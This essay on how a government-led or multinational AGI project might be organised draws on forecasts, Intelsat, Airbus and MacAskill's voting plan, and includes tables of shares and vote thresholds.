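Apollo is only one case. Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked at 35 American innovations in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). They counted a project as government-led if the government both decided when development started and stopped and acquired the result. The share varied a lot between types of technology:

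| Type of innovation | Led by the government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Past AI developments | 23% |

AGI arguably fits every type in the table, so the history can support almost any forecast. In a statistical model that weighted the types equally, the chance of a government-led project was 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

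Anderson-Samways and Delaney then held a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They asked participants to assume that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States builds an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and to estimate how likely it is that a government-led project builds the first one. This criterion is narrower than most definitions of AGI. The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

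Several participants expected the government to be too slow, or to prefer leaving the work to companies. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire an existing system, which would not have counted. Laye wrote that the exercise "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible, but a one-in-three chance does not show that.

The participants divided the 34% among five forms:

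- a government-led consortium of labs, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- nationalisation of a company partway through the work, 4%
- legal compulsion of a company, 3%

Consortia and private contracts were also the most common forms among past government-led projects, and one participant noted that nationalisation did not appear in the historical data. This is weaker evidence for contracting than it seems, because a "consortium" was any project with two or more labs, whoever owned them, even if the government had merged them into a single body. The example given is the Manhattan Project, in which the government owned the plants. Aschenbrenner's merger of the leading labs would presumably count as well.

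The other labels are ambiguous too. A government laboratory could be one run by a contractor, such as Lawrence Livermore, or a company nationalised before the final project began. If the 14% for consortia could fall on either side, projects in labs that stay private account for between 12 and 26 of the 34 percentage points, and projects in government hands for between 8 and 22. The forecast therefore cannot show whether governments are more likely to absorb labs than to contract with them.

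The forecast is also out of date. The workshop took place before July 2025, and so before the Genesis Mission, the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, Senator Sanders's bill and the White House accord of September 2026. Three participants argued that the political climate did not support compelling a company and was unlikely to change, yet within a year the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic. The participants might now put the chance of compulsion above 3%, though perhaps not by much, because the Pentagon wanted to use a model Anthropic had already built, whereas the forecast was about the government deciding when to start and stop training a new one.

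## What do Intelsat and Airbus show about a project owned by several countries?

Intelsat and Airbus showed that several countries can own a project together and still produce something complicated. The United States dominated Intelsat, which bought its satellites from contractors. Airbus had no dominant member, and for thirty years its partners built the aircraft in factories they owned separately.

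### How Intelsat worked

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all of America's international telephone calls, told regulators that it planned a global satellite network. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that the US government disliked the plan. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. It also had little commercial reason to serve developing countries, where the US was competing with the Soviet Union for influence.

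The government left AT&T in private hands but took the network away from it. A 1962 law created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global system with other countries. Communications companies held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The 1964 treaty, whose text appears in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put several layers between the governments and the satellites. Each government either joined directly or named a telecommunications body to pay its share. These members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they paid, and a committee of their representatives made the main decisions. COMSAT managed the system for the committee and bought the satellites from outside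 companies, including Hughes Aircraft, which built the first one.

Companies normally had to bid for the work, and COMSAT needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. If bids were equally good on quality, price and timing, COMSAT was supposed to spread the work among the member countries roughly in line with their shares. Member countries therefore had no guarantee that their companies would win contracts. COMSAT was also the American member of the committee, so it recommended contractors and then cast the largest vote on whether to approve them.

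Votes depended on how much each member expected to use the system. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1% to begin with, and say it could never fall below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together. The treaty limited latecomers to 17%, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would have fallen to 50.6%.)

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. But on fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the margin dropped to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

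Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The United States had obtained good terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system, and COMSAT stopped managing Intelsat in 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

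### The case for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar define AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans. They expect its uses, like those of satellites, to be mainly commercial, so they prefer Intelsat to the Manhattan Project as a model. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose partners because a shared system served its foreign policy better. Its allies got access to the technology and some say over it. The Americans negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions, which let them reach a treaty within two years of the COMSAT law.

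MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the comparison is imperfect. AGI would have much greater military value than communications satellites, so the United States would be less willing to share it. They suggest giving full access only to a small group, such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The United States also depends more on its allies now than in the 1960s, when it needed their agreement on radio frequencies and ground stations but not their technology. For AI it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which gives those countries a reason to hold out for better terms.

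The third difference is that governments have had little to do with building AI so far. This matters most for the choice between absorbing labs and contracting with them. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets in the West, so AT&T could not have launched a network without its help. An AI lab can train a model without comparable help. A new COMSAT would be just another customer of the labs unless governments also gave it some power over them.

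It is also doubtful whether the United States would give up control of AGI as it did with Intelsat. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate was believable and required the United States to give up fairly little. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader's advantage could grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then refuse a similar deal.

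### MacAskill's plan and its votes

MacAskill proposed a specific version of the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His threshold for AGI is higher here, because the AI must also do the work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that are important to the chip industry (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). He says the specifics are almost certainly wrong, and Forethought does not plan to develop the idea further.

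The project would hire one or more frontier labs, pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford, and own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

This is contracting backed by a lot of compulsion. Members would forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power without the project's approval. A lab that lost the competition for the contract might have to stop frontier work, and the winner could sell its next frontier model only to the project. This would give the project the kind of leverage over a lab that NASA had over its spacecraft contractors. The lab's shareholders would still own it, but they might reasonably feel that the government had taken the most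 valuable part of their business.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

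Companies could buy shares but not vote, so the votes would be divided differently from the shares. The plan is unclear about whether the 10% for countries outside the project carries votes. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Which shares vote | Voting shares | US share of the vote | Extra shares the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries outside the project | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
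| All except the 23 for later investors, because companies bought them | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If every share voted, the United States would need the support of all eight other founders, or of a mixture of founders and others. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes and could pass anything on its own. It could also do so if companies bought only 22 of the 23 percentage points, or only 12 if the countries outside the project had no vote.

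In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so with nine founders the United States would need the support of five others. But the voting rule in his draft treaty omits this condition. Under that rule, the United States could end up choosing the lab, and even amending the treaty, by itself.

This looks like an oversight, and restoring the founders' consent would fix it. The 1964 rule handled this better because it required a margin over the largest member's votes, so the United States always needed another member's support, even if its own share grew.

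Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving other countries influence over only a few decisions, because the United States is more likely to join a project that it runs day to day, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. That seems right, but the rules for those few decisions then matter a lot, since they are most of what the other members would be paying for.

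### Keeping secrets among several governments

More members also make secrets harder to keep, as MacAskill accepts. He would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Outside countries would get a share of the profits and cheap access to some models, giving them less reason to steal the weights. Private labs aren't necessarily safer, as Aschenbrenner argues. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that they may need government help to keep weights from a determined state.

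These measures would protect a stored copy of the weights fairly well. But computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the computers would be in the United States. Training methods are even harder to protect, because researchers remember them. Intelsat let its members use the inventions that came out of its contracts without paying royalties. An AGI project could not share its inventions nearly as freely, so its smaller members would get less for their money.

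### How Airbus worked

Airbus Industrie began in December 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a joint business while remaining separate. France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus each held half, and Spain's CASA joined in 1971. The British government had pulled out of the project in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and made the wings. Airbus could therefore use British skills without a British owner until British Aerospace joined in 1979.

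The Airbus partnership coordinated the design and sold the aircraft, while the partners kept their own factories and staff. France did avionics and final assembly, Germany built fuselages, Britain built wings and Spain built tail sections (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, *Airbus for AI*, 2025).

Governments lent the partners much of the cost of developing each new aircraft. The partners repaid these launch loans from sales, so if an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers bore much of the loss. The United States complained that no commercial lender would offer such terms. A 1992 agreement limited the loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost, but in 2004 the United States took the matter to the World Trade Organization, and the European Union complained in turn about American support for Boeing. The WTO found fault with both. It eventually allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion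 of European goods a year, and the EU to put them on $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

Each partner in Airbus was both an owner and a supplier, so it had a reason to charge a high price for its parts and to hide their real cost. The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 to form EADS. In 2001 Airbus became a single company, owned 80% by EADS and 20% by Britain's BAE Systems, and took over the factories and their staff.

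Even then the national sites did not work together smoothly. In 2006 wiring from Hamburg did not fit the new A380 airliners in Toulouse, partly because the two sites used incompatible versions of the same design software. The mismatch helped delay the aircraft by about two years. Still, Airbus had delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time in 2003, 33 years after it began.

### An "Airbus for AI"

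People who propose an Airbus for AI mainly want to help middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China, build advanced AI together. These countries saw again in June 2026 that they depend on American AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the order.

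Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company". Each country would contribute a private firm, such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory. These members would share computers and jointly carry out the expensive first stage of training, then each would adapt the models to its own country's language and run them in local data centres. The company would start with a few labs and existing open models, and would avoid permanent national quotas for the work. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan made a similar proposal in the Taipei Times in 2025, for a public-private lab whose basic models would be free for anyone to build on.

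This resembles the Airbus of 1970, when the partners kept their own factories and staff. But the work of building an AI model is harder to divide among countries than the work of building an aircraft. Hamburg can build a fuselage while a British factory builds the wings, whereas a large training run is one continuous job that works best on one big cluster of chips. Countries could still specialise, for instance in testing or later training, but the most expensive part would probably have to be in one or two places, and the partners would fight politically over where to put it.

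The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) accepts that the partnership would need a few core sites. It proposes pooling computers, researchers and data, and cites both Airbus and Intelsat as precedents, though it warns that both models would need significant changes to move fast enough for AI. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That is encouraging, but the figure includes people who left for American labs and might not want to go back.

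Cost is a bigger problem. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the largest cluster about $21 billion. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a serious attempt would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He counts the whole lab, including experiments, salaries and about three million advanced chips, whereas the Abecassis figures cover only one run and one cluster. He acknowledges that his numbers are rough, but he is surely right to count everything. Brookings reports that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. The EU's latest plan for AI data centres offers at most €10 billion of public money.

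Airbus also pooled firms that already knew how to build good aircraft. Aérospatiale had inherited the Caravelle, a successful jet, and was building Concorde with the British. The middle powers have no AI lab of that standing. Leicht would therefore absorb the best teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere into a new lab, rather than build the project around any of those firms. He would pay perhaps $25 billion for about half of the sector, far less than the trillions that the American labs would cost, but only because these firms are so far behind. His version skips the partnership stage and starts as something like the Airbus of 2001, with governments as the main owners.

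Speed is the other difficulty. Airlines keep an aircraft for decades, so Airbus could start late and still find customers, but AI companies replace their best models every few months. The EU does not expect its first large AI data centres to open until about mid-2028. Brookings concludes that the middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every area, and should concentrate on industrial AI and on critical services such as hospitals and power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system.

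Brookings does think that other projects can learn from how Airbus was organised. One body was responsible for delivering a product, and customers placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European attempt to create a shared cloud-computing system, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Tan and colleagues doubt that governments could guarantee demand for AI as they did for airliners, because AI has hundreds of millions of users instead of a few national airlines. But public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so their orders could at least give a new lab a good start.

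An allied project would need American chips, as Airbus needed American engines for its first airliner. General Electric was happy to sell them, and Leicht hopes Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, would likewise lobby Washington on the project's behalf. He still thinks the United States might cut off the supply, or offer individual members better terms if they left. To discourage departures, he would make any country that left early forfeit what it had paid in.

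MacAskill also suggests that America's allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" unless the United States let them into a joint project. European governments considered a similar threat during the Intelsat negotiations, but realised they lacked the technology to build a rival system and settled for the best deal they could get. MacAskill argues that the allies' threat need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little by agreeing. The allies would probably do better to threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, which they already have and the United States cannot yet replace.
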